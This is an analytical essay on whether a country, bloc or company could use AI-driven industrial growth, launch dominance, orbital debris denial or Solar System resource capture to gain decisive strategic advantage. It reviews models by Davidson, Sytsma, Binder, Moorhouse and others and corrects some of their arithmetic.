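For the leader to produce 99% of total output, the ratio of its output to everyone else's (R) has to reach 99. If the split starts at 60:40, the initial ratio (r) is 1.5, and the leader has to grow (R − 1)/(r − 1) = 98/0.5 = 196-fold. If it starts at 51:49, r is only about 1.04, so reaching 99% takes much longer.

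| Starting split | Leader's growth before it reaches 99% | Follower's growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | about 200-fold | 3-fold |
| 51:49 | about 2,400-fold | 25-fold |

The follower becomes richer in both cases, and may be better off than any country today. Only its share of the world economy falls, but a decisive strategic advantage depends on that share.

In a footnote, Davidson estimates how fast growth would have to become for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. At today's 3% growth, a country 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same growth path. Once output doubles every two years, the leader's 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes it 128 times as large as its rival. This requires the two-year doubling time to last for all 14 years. In the hyperbolic equation, growth keeps accelerating,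 and a leader that started at 3% growth would pass 99% of total output only when its output was doubling in about a month. Davidson thinks cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could both eventually double in weeks.

The lead in years stays fixed while the doubling time falls. Kokotajlo withdrew a similar argument about AI projects when he realised that shared discoveries shorten a lead. The equation avoids this problem only because it assumes that nothing passes between the two countries.

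### Getting past half of world output

Countries that trade freely with each other grow more or less as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained the same AI at the same time, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. So the leader, whether a country or a bloc, has to start with more than half of world output. It could then stop trading without losing its lead, and could use that threat to insist on terms that preserved the lead. Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of output could negotiate terms that took it past half, because its share would shrink towards zero if it stopped trading. He adds that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

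AI itself might raise the United States' share of world output from 25% to more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson writes that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. In a footnote, he applies the eightfold increase to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which goes from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of about 73%. The same increase would take China from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds of world output. From 73%, the United States would have to grow only about 59-fold to reach 99%.

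American output could plausibly pass half of the world's, but Britain's rise is weak evidence that it would. Britain's share of world output grew from about 1% in 1500 to only 8% in 1900. An economy that starts at 1% can also sell to a world a hundred times its size, while one that starts at a quarter has foreign markets only three times its size.

Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Their combined share is about 50.5%: 25% from the United States, 15% from the European Union, 4% from Japan, 3% from Britain, 2% from Canada and 1.5% from Australia. The bloc would lose its majority if Canada left, and to reach 99% it would have to grow about 97-fold while output in the rest of the world stayed constant.

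No country is self-sufficient either. Making advanced chips takes many essential steps in different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make them alone. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the lost output. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so each country's share of world output stays the same. If the leader's output then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, because output would grow more slowly but never fall.

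The example depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while everyone else lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up equal. A country that led in software but imported its chips and machinery could well lose more than the countries that supplied them.

A bloc that outgrew the world would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

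He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some would take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or AI might help them make binding promises never to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A bloc that shared an ideology such as democracy might not expect a similar cause to divide it later, and a single country has a government that could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reason is strong as long as the government controls the economy, but it doesn't apply to an alliance of sovereign states, the only leader that already has half of world output.

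### Technological diffusion

Davidson is least certain about diffusion, which lets followers grow faster than their size alone would allow. He gives the recent example of DeepSeek, which built its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training methods. He also cites a graph OpenAI published when it announced o1, which showed that performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer. The graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Someone who buys a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how it works.

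A leading country could try to guard its technology, but its own companies would want to sell it. Each sale makes the country richer but also spreads the technology, which reduces the country's share of future output. Davidson compares this to a side effect that nobody pays for. If an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German firm, both firms gain, but other Germans also learn something about how to build such machines. A perfectly coordinated United States could charge for that knowledge, but competing American firms would not, so to protect the technology the government would have to ban sales that both buyer and seller wanted. The ban would make the country poorer for a while, and American firms might lose customers to Chinese AI companies.

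He illustrates the difficulty with an imagined case in which the United States has the best AI but Germany has the factories. Cognitive labour is worth more when combined with machines, materials and manual labour, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems would therefore direct workers in German factories, showing them how to build better machines, and eventually robots, with the machines they already have. A single American company selling the AI could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of them.

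In either case, the robots would start out in Germany and build the next generation there. Suppose that a quarter of the first robots are in the United States and the rest are elsewhere. If robots everywhere multiply at the same rate, the United States will still have a quarter of them after ten doublings, so the country with the best AI would have transformed the world economy without increasing its share of it.

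The country where robots are located may not control them. Davidson asks whether American companies could buy most of the world's physical capital over time, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy American technology. A factory in Bavaria that belonged to an American company and could not run without American AI would count towards German output but add little to German power. Germany could still tax or seize the factory, and could probably keep it running if Germany had competent AI of its own or could buy Chinese AI.

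Diffusion would also have to be fast compared with growth. If followers take six months to copy an advance, a leader whose economy doubles every year grows by a factor of only 1.4 in that time. If the leader's economy doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 64, and what the followers have copied may already be obsolete. Kokotajlo's point about leaks applies here, since human engineers would take apart a new machine at human speed even if an AI had designed it a hundred times faster than people could.

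This reasoning works only if the followers lack capable AI. With good AI, they could speed up copying much as the leader speeds up invention, and they would have the leader's finished product as a guide. A lead in AI would therefore be much more valuable if industry grew fastest while the leader's AI was still clearly better. If AI research instead reaches diminishing returns within a year or two while factories keep doubling for a decade, the followers will have nearly equal AI for most of the industrial growth.

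Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The United States does not act as a single coordinated country, and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies, and themselves, for the sake of dominance. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead. A small group that had used AI to seize a government might also make the effort, since it could order the sales to stop.

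### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A lead grows if it reinforces itself faster than diffusion erodes it, and fades otherwise. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models these two effects mathematically. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an initial lead that keeps widening, where the follower cannot catch up in any relevant length of time.

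The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it on. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, matters when investment responds slowly.

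With plenty of hardware and fast investment, the condition for a widening lead is simple. Let a be the rate at which diffusion closes the quality gap by itself, and b the rate at which the gap in use closes. Let β measure how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ how strongly better AI widens use. The leader pulls away if

β × ρ > a × b

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and b are both 0.2 a year, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows even though each gap would close by itself. In another case, which represents AI progress stalling, the two sides are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the follower catches up. If better AI directly speeds up AI research enough to outweigh diffusion, the quality gap widens by itself and the leader always pulls away. Sytsma uses this as a simple stand-in for an intelligence explosion.

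Scarce hardware slows the leader at first because its chips and power supply limit how much AI it can use. But if the leader spends its extra income on hardware, the shortage can become an obstacle for the follower. Slow investment delays a wider income gap but does not prevent it.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years. The table shows the share of runs in which the gap tended to close, and the share in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's.

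| Head start | Gap tends to close, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 58% |

If the two sides had equal populations, a 100-fold gap would give the leader 99% of their combined output, which is about the threshold in the earlier calculation. A leader that rich could spend a tenth of its income on hardware every year, which would be ten times the follower's entire income. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how often the gap closed.

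These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the parameter that determines whether the quality gap widens by itself uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50. Any positive value makes the leader pull away, so about five eighths of the runs were bound to diverge whatever the other parameters were. The upper end of the range rests on guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would survive diffusion. Some of the runs he counts as decisive also produced little dominance within the 20 years. Where the gap was widening but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher at the end.

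Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included the self-widening quality gap. Another 80 depended mainly on reinvestment in hardware, and two on the loop between use and improvement. So in this model, a decisive economic advantage doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but nearly all the runs that reached a 100-fold gap had something like one.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of his two strategies combined restrictions on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's research and construction. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion (only about 80 cases) and 12% of those with one. The other strategy, limiting the spread of the leader's AI to other countries, prevented the gap in 19% and under 1% of cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped considerably,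 especially when there was an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma cites Davidson, and the two agree that an economic lead could compound without force and that diffusion is the main thing that might stop it. In Davidson's equation, growth depends on an economy's total size, which is why the threshold is half of world output. Sytsma instead compares income per person, so a small country could have a 100-fold lead and still produce much less than the rest of the world. He leaves out trade in goods, so he cannot test whether American AI would mostly enrich the owners of foreign factories. His model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its developers keep control of it. In an appendix, he relaxes the first assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible.

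Sytsma also distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States dominates neither, because both have nuclear weapons. An economy with 99% of world output could probably afford the sensors, interceptors and weapons needed to overcome a nuclear arsenal, but its economic advantage would not become a strategic one until it had built them.

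### How fast robotic industry could double

How much a head start matters depends on the doubling time. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about one year soon after AGI, and an independent calculation gives this some support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work. He assumed American production methods of 2017 and no new technology apart from the AI and robots.

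Growth is fast mainly because output is reinvested. Today people consume about four fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment, since there would be no workers to run extra factories. Robots remove that limit and are fairly cheap. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series on the same calculation, also tests what happens if robots cost ten times as much and the AI needs ten times as much computing power.

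| Estimate | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Soon after AGI | About 1 year |
| Binder | Economy already rebuilt for growth, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Binder | The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Binder | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Robots and computing ten times as costly, factories run at today's intensity | Just over 2 years |

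Binder expects today's economy to take time to reach these rates because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. The first doubling of total output would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Those years would give followers time to obtain better AI and begin building too.

Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so the economy settles into steady exponential growth. Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep their relative shares, however fast that rate is, so these estimates do not support the superexponential argument by themselves. They do show how much a head start could matter. Binder notes that a two-year lead would give the leader four times the production. The American lead over China in AI models has averaged seven months since 2023. If two equal-sized economies doubled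 every year, a seven-month lead would produce a 60:40 split. To get from there to 99%, the leader would need technology that kept shortening its doubling time and that the follower could not copy.

Some people expect economic doubling times to shorten. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They describe a progression from human workers directed by AI, to machines that reproduce themselves, to manufacturing with atomic precision. They also consider whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, in which case a country could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

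Most economists expect much less from AI. Daron Acemoglu put its contribution to American output at about 1% over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities, which makes it a poor guide to what AGI would do. Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a more relevant objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, arguing that the tasks AI does badly are weak links that restrain growth. They estimate from American data that machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines. But if production needs every task, the tasks that machines still do badly will limit output even when most others cost almost nothing.

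Binder replies that the remaining tasks would have plenty of workers. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks. This reply adequately supports the case for rapid growth, but it gives weaker support to the case for dominance. If growth stopped at 20-fold, a leader that began with 60% of output would have about 92% by the time it reached that limit, and one that began with 51% would have about 64%. The followers could then catch up.

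Advanced chips may be another bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspects that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year would be hard at any level of spending, because the supply chain is so complex and slow to expand. The reply is that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers can offset long lead times by expanding earlier. This is reasonable for an economy already designed to grow quickly, but less convincing for the first few doublings, when a leader would be trying to turn a short lead in AI into a large lead in industry.

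*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against very rapid growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. That still seems about right. Binder's calculation has since strengthened the physical side of the case, but it assumes full automation, which many economists doubt. The effect of regulation also remains uncertain. Binder expects countries that banned the robots to fall behind those that allowed them, and expects that some country would always allow them.

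### A single company

A company would have to start much smaller than a country. In Davidson's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all the world's useful cognitive labour but very little of its machinery. Even spending $1 trillion a year, it could not buy enough of the rest of the world's physical capital, which Davidson estimates at $400 trillion, or four times annual world output.

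The company would therefore have to build machines that reproduce. In the earlier example, $1 trillion of capital that doubles every month overtakes the rest of the world within nine months if the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. If the rest of the world's capital doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion after nine months, and the company would need a tenth month to overtake it. If the company's own capital doubled only once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, well under 1% of the total.

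Davidson expected the slower rate soon after AGI, so he thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world. He later added that the comparison should start after the burst of software progress that follows AGI, when the company's AI would be much more capable, and that this makes monthly doubling more plausible. The company would also have to keep its lead while it grew, and reaching $400 trillion takes nearly nine doublings. The median time a model has recently stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. If the company's lead lasted that long, each doubling would have to take less than six days.

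Davidson thinks the diffusion of technology would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company could decide as a single organisation which technology to sell and which to keep. But it would have to obtain land, power and materials from suppliers who could see what it was doing and demand a large share of the gains. Its government would also have strong reasons to intervene before the company gained so much industrial capacity and the military power it could support. To succeed, it would need to win the government over, make the government dependent on its services, or take control of the government.

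## Reaching space first and keeping others out

Elon Musk's SpaceX already launches more spacecraft mass than the rest of the world combined. In 2025, it launched 2,225 of the world's 2,712 tonnes, or 82%, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) came second with 10%. Jonathan's Space Pages, which counts mass differently, puts the American share at 85%.

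SpaceX's share of launches is far above the half of world output that Davidson thought a country would need to outgrow everyone else. But rockets do not build more rockets, so a large share of launches does not grow by itself, as a large share of an automated economy might. A lead in launch could still matter if it gave the launcher better AI or if the launcher used it to keep everyone else on Earth.

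### How long the lead in launch is

In September 2025, Musk predicted that SpaceX would carry more than 95% of all mass launched to orbit worldwide in 2026, once Starship, its new and much larger rocket, was flying often. Tesla North's *SpaceX to Deliver 95% of Earth’s Payload by 2026* (2025) reports the forecast and puts SpaceX's share at 86% for April to June 2025. The share fell to 67% between April and June 2026, or about 491 of 733 tonnes, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). China made 26 launches in those three months, up from 19 a year earlier according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2025* (2025), while American launches fell from 54 to 47.

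A single quarter's figures don't reliably show a trend. Companies other than SpaceX launched 31% of spacecraft in that quarter but only about 14% in the one before, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* (2026). BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026) attributes such swings to the schedules of a few satellite constellations.

CASC would have to grow 8.5-fold to match what SpaceX launched in 2025, which would take about eight years at 30% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of commercial launches. That lead is much longer than the American lead in AI models, which is about seven months. But if robotic factories doubled CASC's capacity every year, it would need three years, so the industrial explosion that would make space valuable would also shorten the lead in reaching it.

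Cost is the other part of the lead. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market flotation, cites NASA figures for launch cost of $18,500 per kilogram for the historical average and $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 in 2010. SpaceX wants Starship to cut the historical figure by at least 99%, to $185 or less. By June 2026, Starship had made twelve test flights but had not delivered a payload to orbit. SpaceX expected the first deliveries in the second half of the year.

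### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, so the dominant launch company now also builds AI. It plans to combine the two businesses by putting AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost constant. SpaceX has asked the FCC, the American communications regulator, for permission to operate up to a million such satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) puts the number of satellites now in orbit at 16,910. SpaceX also wants an exemption from the deadlines for deploying satellites, which could let it hold a licence for a very large system long before it was able to build one.

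SpaceX hopes to launch the first of these satellites as early as 2028, and eventually to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year. Its largest data centres on Earth, in and around Memphis, together provide about one gigawatt. Adding 100 gigawatts would mean launching about a million tonnes a year, roughly 370 times what the world launched in 2025. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, SpaceX would need 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day.

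The economics of orbital computing depend almost entirely on Starship. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching a small cluster on a Falcon 9 would cost about $74,000 per chip, compared with $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip itself. At Starship's target of $100 per kilogram, the launch cost would fall to $1,600 per chip. SpaceX concedes that its orbital computing may never become commercially viable and that it needs a fully reusable Starship to make economic sense at scale.

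Google announced a similar research project, Project Suncatcher, in 2025. Google designs its own AI chips but has no rockets, so it would have to buy launches, possibly from SpaceX. Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*, a vendor's blog post, quotes SpaceX as warning that it may put its own payloads ahead of outside customers and additional US government contracts. A dominant launch company could hold back its competitors this way without threatening anyone.

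How much this would matter depends on how scarce electricity becomes on Earth. If AI companies could not get enough power on the ground, a company that added 100 gigawatts a year in orbit might gain a large advantage in computing, and so a lead in AI. But 100 gigawatts is only about 0.5% of the power humanity uses. The satellites would also need chips and solar panels from factories on Earth, which would limit how fast the company could add them unless self-replicating industry beyond Earth took over production.

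SpaceX's AI currently trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. A company that expected to win through its own AI would probably not supply a leading competitor on that scale, although after the first three months either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

The US government also has power over SpaceX. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses its launches, and after the twelfth Starship test it required an investigation before the rocket could fly again. The government depends on SpaceX too, because the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025. If the two worked together, the United States would have most of the world's launch capacity. SpaceX could not easily use its lead against the United States in a dispute, because its launch pads are there.

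### How debris could block departures

Launch denial would make the lead much more important, because it could turn a head start of a few years into exclusive access. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, examined one form of it in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He asks whether debris in low orbit could become so dense that rockets could no longer get through. His model has one equation:

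E[C] = nσvT

The expected number of mission-ending collisions on one departure is E[C] = nσvT. Here n is the density of dangerous debris in pieces per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to it, v is the speed of the debris relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends in the debris zone. The rocket effectively sweeps through a volume of σvT, and multiplying that by n gives the expected number of collisions. If collisions are independent, the chance of getting through is e^(−E[C]).

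Moorhouse estimates the present danger from the rate at which debris disables satellites. He takes this to be about 10^-11 collisions per square metre per second. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres that spends 500 seconds in the zone should then expect

10^-11 × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10^-7

collisions, or five in ten million departures. Satellites face much more danger because they stay in the zone for years, while a departing rocket crosses it in about eight minutes.

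An accident could make things worse by setting off Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep ignoring disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or clearing debris. He then considers a pessimistic aftermath in which far more satellites have broken up, the fragments have ground each other down to the most dangerous sizes, and their total mass is 50 times what he first assumed. Under these assumptions, debris would be 500,000 times as dangerous as it is today.

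| Case | Expected collisions per departure | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | Almost certain |
| Accidental cascade, pessimistic | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| The same with 50 times the mass | 0.25 | 78% |
| Deliberate dispersal, smaller case | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Deliberate dispersal, larger case | 100 | Effectively zero |

Even at 0.25 expected collisions per rocket, an actor could leave Earth by launching about 28% more rockets. An accidental cascade would therefore do little to close off space, but it would destroy many of the satellites that states use to detect missile launches and verify arms agreements. Moorhouse worries that losing them could make a nuclear first strike more attractive.

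### Deliberate dispersal and a slip in the arithmetic

Deliberately adding debris would be worse than an accident because the amount of debris would not depend on how many satellites were already in orbit. An attacker could also make a much larger share of the mass dangerous and would not need a chain reaction. A launch's chance of getting through falls exponentially as the expected number of collisions rises. At ten expected collisions per launch, the rest of the world would need about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one through.

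The mass an attacker would need is harder to establish. In his workings, Moorhouse finds that each kilogram of debris in its most damaging form adds 1.7 × 10^-7 expected collisions per departure. For 100 expected collisions, the attacker would need

100 / (1.7 × 10^-7) ≈ 5.9 × 10^8 kg

or about 590,000 tonnes. Moorhouse gets almost the same number of kilograms but converts it to 58,000 tonnes, which he rounds to 60,000. This is a slip by a factor of ten. His figures of 6,000 tonnes for ten expected collisions, $6 billion to launch them and 40 Starship flights all inherit it. On his own coefficient, the threat is ten times weaker than he states.

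The coefficient has a separate problem, which makes the required mass too high. Moorhouse's estimate of the present risk implies that debris moves at about 10 km per second relative to the rocket for 500 seconds, which is 5,000 km of relative motion. For deliberate dispersal, he uses only the 1,000 km that the rocket travels. Using 5,000 km in both estimates lowers the required mass to about 120,000 tonnes for 100 expected collisions and 12,000 tonnes for ten. After both corrections, the attacker needs roughly twice the mass that Moorhouse gives in his text.

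Twelve thousand tonnes is more than four times the total mass the world launched in 2025. Moorhouse expects the true requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times higher than he calculated, because the calculation assumes that every hit destroys the rocket and that all the debris takes its most damaging form. At present, nobody could put nearly enough into orbit before others intervened.

That could change if launch grows as SpaceX hopes. A company launching a million tonnes a year could lift 12,000 tonnes in under five days and 120,000 tonnes in about six weeks. The mass of debris needed is therefore a good reason to discount the threat today, but a weaker one after an industrial explosion, when closing off space would be most valuable. By then, the outcome would depend more on whether rockets could survive the debris and whether other states would tolerate the attempt.

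### Why denial by debris is a weak route to dominance

Launch vehicles carry little protection against debris today because collisions are so unlikely. Forethought represents better protection by dividing the expected number of fatal collisions by a factor p:

E[C] = nσvT / p

If a shield stops 99% of the hits that would otherwise be fatal, p is 100. A rocket facing 100 such hits would suffer one fatal collision on average and get through 37% of the time, or 90% of the time if p were 1,000. As debris increases, a defender with shields only has to raise p in proportion to keep the same odds, while one without shields would need exponentially more rockets.

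The International Space Station already uses a suitable kind of shield, in which a thin outer sheet shatters a fast fragment and spreads its energy over a wide area before it reaches the main wall. Moorhouse estimates that such a shield would add about ten tonnes to a rocket the size of Falcon 9, compared with 75 tonnes for a single thick wall. Larger rockets could carry these shields more easily, because their surface area grows more slowly than their volume. He is less sure how well the shields would work against debris chosen to defeat them, but thinks the departing rocket ultimately has the advantage.

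Debris in low orbit also falls back to Earth, often within months for small fragments, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it to maintain the barrier. Other states would see the launches. They know where the large launch sites are and could attack them with ordinary weapons. Inspection agreements could make a secret attempt even harder. Using a base on the Moon would protect the attacker's launch sites from a quick strike, but Moorhouse thinks it would be less practical than working from Earth.

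The attacker would also destroy its own satellites. SpaceX operates about 9,600 Starlink satellites, roughly three quarters of all active manoeuvrable satellites, and they bring in most of its revenue. The company best able to fill low orbit with debris therefore has the most to lose from it. An isolated state with few satellites would lose much less, but it would also lack the rockets. For such a state, debris makes more sense as a blackmail threat than as a way to gain control of space.

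To benefit from a blockade, the attacker would first have to send out a totipotent craft, Toby Ord's term for a self-sufficient spacecraft that could eventually build everything a civilisation on Earth could build. Rivals could send a much simpler craft before the blockade was in place, since it would only need to stop or delay the first one.

Moorhouse's main strategic objection is that a blockade adds little for an actor strong enough to enforce one. The rest of the world would probably form a coalition against the blockader, and the blockade would end if the coalition won. If the blockader won, it would already dominate Earth, and it could have pursued that dominance directly without filling orbit with debris.

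This seems right for most actors, but less so for a state with a large nuclear arsenal. Even if such a state could not dominate anyone, its rivals might hesitate to bomb its launch sites. It would only need to deter them until its spacecraft were established, which could be much easier than ruling them. But its rivals might also have nuclear weapons, and they would have strong reasons to threaten war if they believed they were about to lose the Solar System for good.

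### Stopping rockets during ascent

Moorhouse thinks that sabotaging launch sites or intercepting rockets on their way up could prove far more effective than debris at denying launch, though he did not examine either method. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the note, he adds that militaries have very likely already considered interception during ascent as a defence against nuclear missiles.

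Unlike debris, interception could spare the rockets and satellites of the state using it. It would also be easier than full missile defence. In a nuclear war, hundreds of missiles might be launched within an hour, some from hidden submarines. The whole world made only 325 orbital launches in 2025, mostly from large sites that everyone can watch. A state could therefore become able to stop every launch to orbit well before it could disarm a nuclear rival. If the interceptors had to be in orbit, the state that dominated launch could put them there most easily.

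But shooting down another state's rocket would be an act of war, and the state blocking launches would have to be willing to keep doing it for years. Rivals could respond by attacking the interceptors, launching many rockets at once or threatening nuclear retaliation. Nobody seems to have worked out publicly which side advanced AI would favour, so interception remains the largest open question about launch denial.

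Moorhouse points out that an actor could gain control of space mainly by growing faster, if it reached the energy and materials beyond Earth first and used them to expand before others arrived. Such an actor might not need to deny anyone access.

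## Taking the energy and materials of the Solar System

Industry beyond Earth could grow through a loop. Machines mine an asteroid or a planet and make solar collectors from the material, and the collectors power more mining. If the machines can also build more machines, their owner needs to launch very little from Earth after the first shipment. The loop can then continue until it runs out of material, sunlight or some scarcer ingredient, and if it continues long enough, the collectors form a Dyson swarm around the Sun.

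The speed of the loop depends partly on how long a collector takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* calls this the energy payback time. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into building more panels and nothing else limited growth, their number could double only about once a week. The same limit applies in space, but sunlight there is constant and can be much stronger. A square metre at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9,000 watts, compared with about 1,400 at Earth's.

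### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how long it would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm that could supply the energy for sending probes to other galaxies. The paper assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that a person can perform.

Their swarm would cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. If half of Mercury's mass went into the collectors, each square metre of the swarm could weigh 3.9 kg, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The timing depends on five assumptions.

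| Part of the process | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Starting equipment | One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury |
| Collector efficiency | One third, after beaming the power back to the planet |
| Launch | One tenth of the power, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram |
| Usable material | Half of what the machines launch |
| Processing | Five years to make a collector and put it in orbit |

On these assumptions, the machines would finish mining Mercury in 31 years and 85 days. Processing the last of the material would take another five years, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

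Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes about 55 doublings, at seven or eight months each. The last doubling uses half of all the material, and the one before it a quarter. Four years contain six or seven doublings, so about 99% of the planet would still be there four years before the end. Someone watching from Earth could see decades of apparently modest mining before nearly all of the planet disappeared in those last four years.

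Energy hardly limits this schedule. Each square metre of collector would deliver enough power to launch 2.9 kg a day, half of it usable, so it could supply the material for another square metre in under three days. The five years of processing are what slow the loop down. If each collector can supply material for k new ones a year, and they take τ years to start working, the loop settles into a growth rate g given by

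g × e^(gτ) = k

Here k is about 134. The table shows how much depends on τ.

| Processing time | Doubling time | 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 to 9 months | 39 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 11 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | Under 2 years |

The formula gives slightly slower results than Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, so the rows are more useful for comparison than as forecasts. The five-year processing time is a cautious guess for machines that nobody has designed. But a shorter processing time wouldn't help on Mercury, because another constraint would get in the way.

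### Heat and missing factories

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* examines what would happen to a planet that received a large part of the Sun's power. Mercury can lose heat only by radiating it from its surface. To radiate away the Sun's entire output, that surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin. Mercury's iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant solid known melts at about 4,000. Moving the heat deeper into the planet would help only briefly, because at full power all of Mercury would melt within hours.

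The machines would reach this limit after roughly two decades, and from then on adding collectors in orbit would not let them use more power. If half the energy became waste heat, a smaller share than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, dismantling the planet would take about 50 years at a surface temperature of 4,000 kelvin, about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. The 31-year schedule therefore would not work for Mercury unless someone finds a way to remove the material without heating the ground.

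The failure matters less for a struggle over power on Earth. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury could radiate 6.7 × 10^19 watts, over three million times what humanity uses. A project held to this limit would still have far more energy than any country, but it would stop growing exponentially, which would give a rival time to catch up.

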